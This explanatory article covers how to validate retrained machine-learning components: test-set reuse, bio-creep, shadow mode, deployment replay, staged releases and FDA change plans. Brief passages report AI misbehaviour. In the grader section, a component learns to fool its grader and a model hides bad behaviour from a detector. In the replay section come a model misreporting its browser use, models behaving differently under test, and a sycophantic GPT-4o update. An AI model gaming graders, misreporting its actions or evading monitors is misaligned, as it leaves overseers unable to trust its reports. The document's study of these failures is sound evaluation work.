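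*Inverse probability weighting* can estimate the risk without treatment by giving more weight to untreated patients of the kinds that are usually treated. In the example above, one in five severe cases went untreated, so each untreated severe case counts as 5. Four in five mild cases went untreated, so each of those counts as 1.25. The weighted number of complications is 80 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 600 among 1,000 patients, which gives the correct risk of 0.6.

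The method works here because the records include severity, the only factor that affected both treatment and risk. If doctors had also relied on something nobody wrote down, such as how frail a patient looked, the result could still be wrong. Teams also need to know when each treatment started and stopped. If doctors treat every severe patient, there are no untreated severe patients to weight. Following a model strictly can therefore leave the hospital without the data needed to correct it, unless the hospital keeps a randomised group.

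*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, when the assumptions hold, a model of what would happen without its own use can stay the same under retraining, although it does not minimise the error on the outcomes observed once it is in use. In the first hospital example, it would keep predicting a risk of 0.6 while doctors reduced the observed risk to 0.42. A team that judged it by ordinary accuracy would see an error of 18 percentage points and might replace it with the model that predicts 0.46, even though that model leads to more complications.

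## When test results leak into training

Engineers often retrain a component because the system failed a test. In the earlier question-answering example, the team added the failed question about Ottoman provinces to the retriever's training data. If the system then passes the same test, the team can't tell from that result whether the retriever has learned to distinguish historical questions from modern ones or has only memorised which article goes with this question.

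Even if the failures stay out of the training data, a team that retests only those cases will probably see an improvement. Yan and colleagues compared two equally accurate image classifiers, and replacing one with the other could make nearly a quarter of the old failures disappear without changing accuracy.

Test results can influence training when a team copies test cases into the training data, chooses between versions by their test scores, or trains a component to get high scores from the model that grades it.

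### Copied test cases

Copying can happen by accident, especially with language models, because companies train them on huge amounts of web text. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares this to exam preparation. A weaker model that has trained on similar questions can outrank a better one that has not. One remedy is to train every model on the same examples of the task before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared.

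*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends a stricter rule, treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it over a network. Under this rule, a team whose system calls another company's language model can use each test only once. The rule is cautious, since the other company may never train on the questions, but the team usually has no way to check.

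A team could instead keep adding new failures to the test set, so that the test gets harder as the system improves. But researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress on such tests can stall after a few rounds, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Choosing versions by their scores

A team that chooses between versions by their scores can approve a useless update by luck. Suppose it tests 20 useless updates at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that the team approves at least one.

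In that example, the team planned its updates without looking at earlier results. In *adaptive* reuse, the team uses earlier results to decide what to try next, which can inflate scores much faster. Suppose 100 models answer a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. The best model will score about 54% by luck. If the team reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and then has all 100 models vote on each question, the vote will score about 60% on this test but 50% on new questions. The team needs only the 100 scores to do this, not the correct answers. A team does something similar, though less extreme, when it keeps every change that raised the score and builds the next version on those changes.

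*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives general rates for the error in test scores. If a team chooses *k* models in advance and tests them on *n* cases, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log *k*/*n*). If the team uses earlier test results to choose later models, the largest error can be as large as √(*k*/*n*). For 100 models and 10,000 cases, these are about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

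Adaptive reuse can also happen within a single project. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of a model that explains blood pressure using hundreds of facts about people's diets. If an analyst picks the foods that happen to correlate with high blood pressure in the data and then tests the model on the same data, the result will look convincing even if no food has any effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) simulated an analyst who made this mistake with a separate test set and overestimated the model's accuracy. Standard methods that rotate or resample the test cases would not have prevented the overestimate.

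The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set is never a true test set again once information from it reaches the person building the model. It suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round, demoting the used one to a *validation set*, which developers may use to choose between versions.

### Fifty bad updates and 100 test cases

New test cases can be expensive, especially in medicine, where experts may have to label each one. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies what happens when a developer tests many updates on the same cases. It measures each model by its *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

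In the first simulation, the original model was already the best possible. A simulated developer tried 50 updates, each of which changed the weight that the model gave to one irrelevant input. A naive procedure tested every update on the same 100 cases at the 10% level. If an update passed, the developer pushed the same weight further in the same direction.

The procedure approved at least one bad update in 75% of runs. Based on the test results, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 by the end, but it had actually fallen by an average of 0.025. The developer saw only whether each update had passed, not the test cases or scores.

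This developer was trying to exploit the test, which had only 100 cases, so an honest team with a larger test set would probably do much better. But an automated search that keeps whatever passes could exploit a test in much the same way without anyone intending it.

### Sharing out the risk of a bad approval

Feng and colleagues' remedy limits the chance of approving any bad update over the whole series of tests. In their simulations, this limit was 10%.

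1. Before testing begins, the team sets the maximum number of tests and the total chance of error it will accept.
2. After each test, it tells the developer only whether the update passed. The developer's next proposal can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of passes and failures so far.
3. The team divides the error allowance among the updates that the developer might propose after every possible sequence. Likely sequences can get larger shares.
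4. When an update passes, the team recycles its share by adding it to the shares of later tests. When an update fails, its share is gone.

If the developer learns only whether each update passed or failed, the possible sequences of results can be counted. With 15 tests, there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different points at which the developer could propose an update. If the team divided 10% equally among them, each update would have to pass at a level of about 0.0003%. Unequal shares and recycling are useful because few good updates could pass at that level on a small test set.

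In a simple example of recycling, the team plans ten updates in advance and gives each a share of 1%. If the first update passes, its share goes to the second, which the team then tests at 2%. If the second also passes, the team tests the third at 3%. If the third fails, the team loses that 3% and tests the fourth at 1%.

This does not increase the overall risk. If an approval was correct, the team can safely reuse the share. If it was wrong, the team has already made the one mistake that the 10% allows for, and further mistakes don't change the chance of making at least one.

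Two versions of the method also use the fact that successive updates are similar, so their test results tend to be too high or too low together. In one version, before testing starts, the developer writes down a plan for producing updates. The closer the real updates stay to the plan, the easier it is for good ones to pass.

In a second simulation, an honest developer retrained a model on a growing set of data and could test up to 15 updates on 800 cases. When the error allowance was divided equally, an average of 2 updates passed. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the versions that allowed for similarity raised it to 5 and 5.5. Most of these updates were real improvements, and the final model's AUC was 0.80 with the best method, compared with 0.75 for equal division. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive care records, but the differences were smaller.

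The main drawback is that a developer whose update fails learns nothing about why. Retraining on system data depends on studying failures, so a team would need other cases for diagnosis. *Thresholdout*, proposed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, releases more information. It returns the score on the training data unless this differs noticeably from the score on the test data, in which case it returns the test score with random noise added. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a research page from the US regulator of medical devices, reports that Thresholdout made scores less inflated but also less precise. Feng and colleagues warn that such methods can require test sets far larger than most medical developers have.

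### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can make a model worse even if every test uses new data. This can happen when an update is allowed to lose a little on one measure if it gains on another. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and an update may lose up to 5 points on either measure if it improves the other. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Both updates follow the rule, but the model is now 1.25 points worse on both measures. After five such pairs of updates, it would be 6.25 points worse on both.

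Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug can be almost as good as the last, but the newest can still be much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of proposals with the same pattern of gains and losses as in the example. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version approved about nine updates, which lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

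Comparing each update only with the original model prevented nearly all of this decline, but it can let a model lose later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Both measures ended at about 75% when updates were compared only with the original model, and at about 80% under a stricter policy that required each update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far. In the bio-creep simulation, the stricter policy approved only about one update on average and kept both measures at about 78%.

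The stricter policy also approves good updates more slowly, and it limits the number of bad approvals only within a moving window, which was 15 rounds in the simulations. Feng, Emerson and Simon concluded that their automatic policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Their main results also assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same, which is often untrue once a model is in use.

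### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Machine-learning researchers have tested thousands of models on the same public benchmarks. The evidence suggests that this reuse has usually made the scores only slightly less reliable, though in theory it could have made them meaningless.

Much of this evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors can submit predictions many times and see their scores on one part of the test set, while their scores on a hidden part decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the best submissions, the visible score typically exceeded the hidden score by less than one percentage point.

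Five of the 34 competitions that measured accuracy had larger gaps. One had not divided its test cases randomly, and the other four had too few cases or too little variety. One of those four had only 90 cases in the visible part, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing training settings on the test set by training 36,000 models on five tasks. In each search, they tried 30 combinations of settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points for small photographs and by 1.0 to 1.6 points for a language task with far fewer examples.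 In nearly half of the searches on photographs, both methods chose the same settings. The ranking of model types hardly changed between the two methods, and the same type came first on each task under both. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly found that choosing settings by validation score did no harm in about 60% of searches.

One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. Testing 100 similar models therefore gives far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. The size of the test set also matters. If nobody adapts the models to earlier results, 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models and be 95% confident that every score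 is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

Tests with many possible answers are also harder to exploit. Feldman et al. (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved an upper limit on how much reusing a test set can inflate scores. When the test set is used few times relative to its number of cases, this limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of possible answers, so it would be about ten times lower with 200 possible answers than with two.

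This evidence is less reassuring for a team that retrains one component. System tests are often small, and a gain of one or two points from retraining may be no larger than the inflation on the language task. Fregonara and colleagues found stable rankings when they tuned every model on the same test set. In retraining, usually only the new version has benefited from the test results, and they warn that comparing a tuned model with an untuned one favours the tuned model. They also searched at random, so no choice of settings depended on an earlier result, and they did not measure how inflation builds up over many searches.

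Selection can also favour one test over others, which may partly explain why the driving models that Gao and colleagues tested did better in their home simulators.

### Training against the grader

A team that can't check every answer by hand may use another model as a grader, both to reward a component during training and to test it afterwards. The component can then learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose a reader answers 70% of questions correctly. The grader accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts 10% of wrong answers that sound cautious and 40% of those that sound confident. If all the wrong answers sound cautious at first, the reader scores 70 + 3 = 73%. If training teaches the reader to always sound confident, its score rises to 70 + 12 = 82%, although it still answers only 70% of questions correctly. Training a model against a detector of bad behaviour can also make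 the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

Using a different grader for the final test helps only if the two graders make different mistakes. Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own answers, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. A team can estimate and correct this bias by having people check some of the answers. But if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers that people check. A team with 500 human-checked answers would do at least as well by having people check another 500 and not using the judge.

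### Waymo's learning cycle

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes three AI components in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates virtual traffic, and the Critic evaluates the Driver's performance. Waymo adapts all three from a single large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, and then trains smaller, faster models to imitate the large versions.

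The Driver learns partly by practising in the Simulator, where it earns rewards and penalties. It also learns from real trips, in a cycle with four steps:

1. The Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better response to each situation and trains the Driver on it.
3. The retrained Driver drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
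4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk.

The Critic therefore helps select the failures Waymo trains on and then checks whether training fixed them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) warns more generally that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework."

Because the Driver, the Critic and the Simulator all come from the same foundation model, they could share its weaknesses. If the model represents some situation badly, such as a pedestrian partly hidden by glare, the Driver might not slow down, the Critic might not flag the error, and the Simulator might rarely create such a scene. This is an inference from the design, not a fault that Waymo has reported.

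Shared errors could also make a car look safer than it is. Suppose the Driver handles 100 scenes badly. A Critic whose mistakes are unrelated to the Driver's reports 90 of them, while a Critic with many of the same weaknesses reports only 40. If the company fixes every reported failure, both Critics will report none, but the Driver will still handle 10 scenes badly in the first case and 60 in the second.

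One reply to this concern is that a Critic reviewing a recorded trip can use information the Driver did not have, including what happened next. Another is that Waymo's cars have a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws and can act as a backstop if a path is unsafe. Waymo describes this layer as independent, though it also uses AI. But checking the path may not help much if the car has failed to detect the pedestrian.

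The strongest reply is the record on real roads, which includes crashes whether or not the Critic would have predicted them. In December 2025, Waymo reported well over 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. By August 2026, the total had passed 200 million miles. Such a low crash rate would be unlikely if shared errors often caused serious crashes. But the record can't rule out a shared weakness in very rare situations, and every retrained Driver starts with no real-world miles of its own.

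## Validating a retrained component before and after release

A retrained component has no track record of its own, so a team needs evidence from both before and after its release. The steps below go roughly from the least to the most resource-intensive, and only the last two expose users to the new version.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record where every training case came from | Test cases in the training data, labels from a faulty source | Influence through people, such as an engineer who has read the test failures |
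| 2. Divide system data by time, site or incident before anyone inspects it | Memorised incidents, weakness at new sites or in later months | Changes that have not happened yet |
| 3. Run component tests on the old and new versions | Regressions on known types of case | Harm to other components |
| 4. Probe whether the component still does its job | Role drift | Drift that the probes do not cover |
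| 5. Retest downstream components on the new outputs | Dependence on the old version's errors | Errors that build up over many actions |
| 6. Run closed-loop system tests on a sealed set | Compounding errors, failures of the whole system | Rare failures, anything the simulator gets wrong |
| 7. Run the new version silently beside the old | Crashes, delays and disagreements on live inputs | Consequences of the new version's actions |
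| 8. Release in stages | Real consequences and user reactions | Slow or very rare harm |
| 9. Monitor, and keep the old version ready | Later changes, failures too rare for testing | Harm that nobody records |

### Recording and dividing the data

A *lineage record* shows where a training case came from. For a logged question, it might give the date, the customer, the component versions running at the time, the source of the label, and the failure that led the team to choose the question. Software can then check whether a training case and a test case have the same origin. If a labeller proves unreliable, the team can find and remove that person's labels.

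The team should next split the data into training and test sets, keeping all images from the same incident in the same set. Suppose a car nearly hits a cyclist and its log contains 300 images of the event. If the team randomly assigns 80% of all images to training and 20% to testing, about 60 of these images will become test cases, and nearly identical ones will be in the training data. The new version could then pass those tests by recognising that one cyclist.

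Splitting test data from training data by site checks whether a component works somewhere new, and splitting by time checks whether it works on later data. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain that if a condition becomes steadily more common over five years of training data, an ordinary model will fit the middle of that period and underestimate the current risk. Testing on the latest months would reveal this error, which a random sample from the same five years would hide.

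Software can divide new incidents automatically, for example by sending a random tenth of them to the sealed test set before anyone reads them. The team then can't use those incidents to diagnose faults. But it must still investigate serious accidents, and any that engineers study must be removed from the sealed set. The set will then contain a smaller proportion of serious accidents than occurs in real use.

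### Comparing the two versions case by case

Suppose a team runs both versions of a component on the same 1,000 cases. The old version fails 40 and the new one fails 30.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 945 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 15 |

The update fixed 25 cases and broke 15. *McNemar's test* uses only these 40 cases, because the other 960 do not distinguish between the versions. If neither version were better, each of the 40 would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

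(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5.

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), or about 15% by an exact calculation, so the team doesn't have clear evidence that the new version is better. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, the statistic would be 5.0 and p about 0.025. If the update had fixed 10 of the original 1,000 cases and broken none, the failure rates would still be 4% and 3%, but the statistic would be 10, which is strong evidence. These p-values assume a single planned comparison, so a team that has tried several versions needs to correct for repeated tests.

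The team should inspect the 15 new failures whatever the average result, because twelve of them might involve pedestrians at night while most of the 25 fixes might be trivial. Some of the new failures may also be random variation, which the team can estimate by running the old version twice and counting how many results change. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that predict how a scene will develop, treats a newly failing test as a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. It also recommends keeping the result from every test configuration. A case that passes in three of four configurations both before and after an update may have started failing in one and passing in another.

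When an update breaks hundreds of cases, it helps to look for groups of cases that got worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divided the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified into small groups in which the coding agent had behaved similarly and had either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. Changing the agent's model from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus raised the share of bugs it fixed from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of the 52 groups got worse. In another test, a new prompt raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 groups got worse. Some of these declines are probably chance, because the groups averaged fewer than ten bugs, one additional failure was enough to count as a decline, and a group in which the old version had fixed everything could only stay the same or get worse.

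*Alteron* (2026) automates comparisons between versions of a text classifier. It changes each input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the label, then stores the original and changed inputs as pairs in a fixed test set, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any tampering. It tests each new version against the last accepted one and can block a release if the increase in failed pairs exceeds a threshold. Because it compares only with the last accepted version, losses below the threshold could add up over many releases, as in bio-creep.

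### From the component to the whole system

After the component tests, the team checks whether the retrained component still does its intended job. For example, it can alter the passages given to a reader model to see whether the answers change to match. The team then runs the existing downstream components on the new outputs. If these components also need retraining, the team has to test the new combination. It should also save the old versions as a set so that it can restore a combination that worked.

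A component can fail its own test without making the system unsafe. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a simulated car that parks itself. Its detector must locate nearby pedestrians to within a set distance, and the whole system must never hit a pedestrian while the car is moving. The detector's error might slightly exceed its limit without causing a collision, because the car still stops in time.

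A system that passes every closed-loop test may still have a nonzero failure rate. If each run has a probability *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 runs, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team would need about 4,700 runs to support the same claim.

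The runs also have to resemble real use and be independent. If 3,000 test scenes come from 60 drives, and scenes from the same drive tend to pass or fail together, the evidence may be little stronger than 60 independent trials would give. That would support only a failure rate below 5%. The rule also doesn't apply if the team fixes each failure and repeats the same 3,000 runs until they all pass.

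This method cannot assess very rare failures. Esen and Liao cite an estimate that developers would need at least 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving to show that a highly automated car can operate without a fatal accident. No team could repeat that much driving for every retrained version.

### What shadow mode cannot show

In *shadow mode*, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but the system acts only on the old version's outputs. The team can check whether the new version is fast enough and handles inputs that its tests lacked. It can also review the requests on which the versions disagree. If they agree on 98% of 100,000 requests, reviewers have 2,000 to examine, but they will not see errors that both versions make in the same way. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any test that looks for faults by comparing similar systems has this limit.

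Shadow mode is an open-loop test of the new version, even on a real road. The system never takes the new version's actions, so the test can't show their consequences. Suppose a new steering model aims one degree too far to the left. At 10 metres per second, a car that followed it would be about half a metre off course after three seconds, and its camera would be recording the road from an unfamiliar position. In shadow mode, the old model keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log shows only a series of one-degree differences between the two models.

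Similarly, users can't react to an answer they never see, and a hidden medical warning can't lead to treatment. This is an advantage for a hospital's first model, because the hospital can measure the model's accuracy without a feedback loop. An older model already in use can still distort the outcomes, as SPARRA version 3 may have done in Scotland.

### Replaying real conversations

A team can run a similar test on recorded inputs to compare many versions before releasing any of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

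1. They took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use, and removed identifying information.
2. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and discarded the rest.
3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. Another model checked the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new ones.
5. After release, they checked real replies in the same way and compared the rates.

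OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For comparison, OpenAI also tested the models on prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying the conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the earlier prompts. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

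A simpler forecast, that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, was harder to improve on. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, and it was not more accurate overall. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a team most needs to know about before release. Replay was closer for 8 of those 11 types.

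The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Using conversations with an older model mattered less. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

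Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of conventional tests.

Like shadow mode, replay is open-loop, because the user never responds to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns, though this might not hold for behaviour that develops slowly over a conversation. Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its current method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

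Agents are harder to replay because they use tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the tool results from an old investigation and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. But if the new model would run a different search, the recording does not contain the result. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code files, examples of past tool results and read-only access to online services. Another model, asked to identify the real run, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked this additional information, the figure was 11.6%.

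### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the new version handles a small share of real use at first, and the team increases the share if the results are good. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day and the new version fails badly on one in 10,000. If the new version handles 1% of requests for a day, the team can expect about one failure and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. At 10%, the team can expect about ten. The small first stage limits the harm, but a day without failures is weak evidence that the version is safe to release to everyone.

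Each stage also has to last long enough for the team to observe outcomes, which takes a month for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. The team should decide in advance what would stop the release. These criteria should include warnings from expert testers as well as user ratings, since OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because of good ratings.

After the full release, the team keeps the old version ready and continues to look for failures that the tests missed. In Esen and Liao's parking system, a separate monitor compares the detector's output with estimates of depth and motion. The detector usually missed animals in the simulated car park because its training data had none, but the monitor still raised the risk level and sent a signal to stop the car.

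Esen and Liao propose collecting images of animals and retraining the detector. The next test would need to include an object still missing from the training data, such as a shopping trolley, to show that the retrained detector copes better with unfamiliar objects in general and not only with animals.

### Waymo's readiness review

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides whether a new version of its driving system is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that the company uses the process for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new types of vehicle. The review has twelve criteria:

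1. System safety: engineers have analysed the hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and have dealt with those above the risk target.
2. Cybersecurity: they have assessed how easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do.
3. Verification and validation: the system passes explicit checks for its requirements, and engineers assess the risk of any it does not pass.
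4. Collision avoidance: in conflicts that other road users cause, it does well enough against a reference model, such as one of an alert, unimpaired human driver.
5. Predicted collision risk: its predicted collision rates, at each level of severity, compare acceptably with human rates.
6. Impeded progress: it does not stop, slow down or get stranded too often.
7. Rules of the road: it meets targets for obeying traffic laws.
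8. Vulnerable road users: it behaves acceptably around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
9. High severity: it performs well enough in situations that could cause serious injury.
10. Conservative severity estimates: engineers have judged each reported bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and have resolved it.
11. Risk management: they track the remaining risks and deal with them by set deadlines.
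12. Field safety: staff monitor cars on the road and can suspend the service.

The fifth criterion also includes a comparison with earlier releases to look for regressions. The prediction combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they might have turned out. Waymo uses road data from earlier versions when it considers their behaviour still relevant. This gives the company far more data, but they are weaker evidence if retraining has changed how the car drives.

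Waymo sets the targets before each review. The owner of each test method reports the results, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board weighs the twelve results together rather than adding them into one score, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release. It also sets the terms of the release, including the weather and roads it covers, the maximum mileage, how that mileage is divided between cities, and the speed of the rollout. These limits reduce the number of people at risk if the predictions are too optimistic.

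Favarò and colleagues work for Waymo and do not publish the targets or the results of any review, so outsiders can judge the structure of the process but not how strict it is. They warn that the twelve criteria are not sufficient without the processes and tools around them. Waymo does have staff who examine and challenge the case for safety independently of those who run the tests.

### How much retesting does a small update need?

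The argument for retesting the whole system every time is that nobody can reliably predict what a change will affect. Kästner and colleagues give an example from the captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied. The system described a teddy bear on a computer, although the picture contained no computer. Correcting the detector's list of objects made the caption worse, because the new caption added a person who wasn't there. The version of Baidu's Apollo driving system that Kästner and colleagues cite had 18 machine-learning models, which creates many more opportunities for such interactions.

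Testing only what changed avoids a full retest, which takes time, costs money, may delay the repair of a known fault, and can use up a sealed test set. With ordinary software, tools can often trace which tests an edit could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach does not work for retrained models. A tool that checked the source code selected no tests because the code had not changed, while one that checked the file of model weights selected every test because that file changed with each update.

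Qin and colleagues tried a different approach on a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg into a hole, using separate modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. They trained four versions of each module and treated each of 48 swaps between versions as an update. A full retest ran the whole sequence 100 times. A component test, which took less work, measured how often a module completed the task when it controlled the robot alone, and they could reuse that score in later decisions. Their hybrid rule used the component test if the two versions' scores differed by at least 10 points, and the full retest otherwise.

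| Rule | Correct decisions | Regressions missed, out of 24 | Full retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test only | 75% | 11 | 0 |
| Full retest every time | 75% | 12 | 48 |
| Hybrid | 81% | 9 | 24 |

These results depend on how Qin and colleagues defined a correct decision, so they may not show that full retests are unnecessary. An update counted as a regression unless it raised the success rate in the 100 runs, while the full retest accepted any drop of less than 5 points. All 12 of the full retest's misses fell within that tolerance. Without the tolerance, the full retest would have been right almost by definition, because the correct answers came from the same runs. In an earlier analysis with 30 runs, the full retest was right 87.5% of the time and the component test 64.6%. The hybrid rule made only three more correct decisions than full retesting, which could be chance.

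The versions also differed unusually widely. One reaching module succeeded 88% of the time by itself, while the other three succeeded no more than 27% of the time. Most retraining changes a component much less, so the hybrid rule would usually require a full retest.

A second task, opening a door, showed that a component's position in the sequence also matters. Replacing a poor grasping module with a good one raised the system's success rate from 0% to 83%. Replacing the placing module instead, with one that succeeded 80% of the time by itself, left the rate at 0% because the robot failed before it reached that stage.

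Other ways of choosing tests have similar limits. Muse and colleagues ran up to four bugs from each group on the new version and used the agent's logs to predict which groups had got worse. Their best variants scored about 0.6, where a random order would score about 0.5 and a perfect one about 0.75. With 52 groups, the method first requires running up to 208 of the 500 bugs, about two-fifths of a full retest. Many coding agents use a language model to choose the tests. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), these agents can miss regressions when the model leaves out a relevant test, and reject good changes when it includes an irrelevant one.

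A compromise is to run a small fixed set of tests after every change and the full system test only after riskier ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of important tasks and past failures after any change to the model, the prompts or the search ranking, and after major changes to the documents. The new answers may be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not introduce factual errors, leak private information or weaken refusals.

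How thoroughly to validate a retrained component should depend more on the possible harm than on the size of the change. If a bad search result is easy to notice and the team can restore the old version in minutes, component tests, a fixed set of system tests and a staged release may be enough. A small change to a car's detector can affect how the car brakes, and a crash can't be undone, so a closed-loop system test is worth the effort because it gives stronger evidence.

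When a model updates continually, there is no time to validate each version, so Jenkins and colleagues suggest validating the updating process instead. The model predicts each new patient's outcome before learning from it, and the hospital tracks the accuracy of those predictions over time. If the model updates daily and covers 50 patients a day, one day gives too few predictions to measure accuracy well, but 100 days give 5,000. A single bad version could still have little effect on the average, so the hospital would also need to limit how much the model can change in a day.

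## What regulators require of systems that are retrained

A regulator approves a medical AI model based on tests of one version, and those tests do not cover the versions that retraining produces. Hospitals may spend years using a model with known faults if every retrained version needs a new approval, but if no retrained version needs one, the original tests soon become weak evidence about the model in use.

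The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved *locked* models, which a manufacturer could not significantly change without applying again. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer describes future changes in its application to sell a device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

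### The three parts of a change plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain. The current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from new equipment, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The company also states how often it expects to update the model, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but suggests limiting how much they can change the model.

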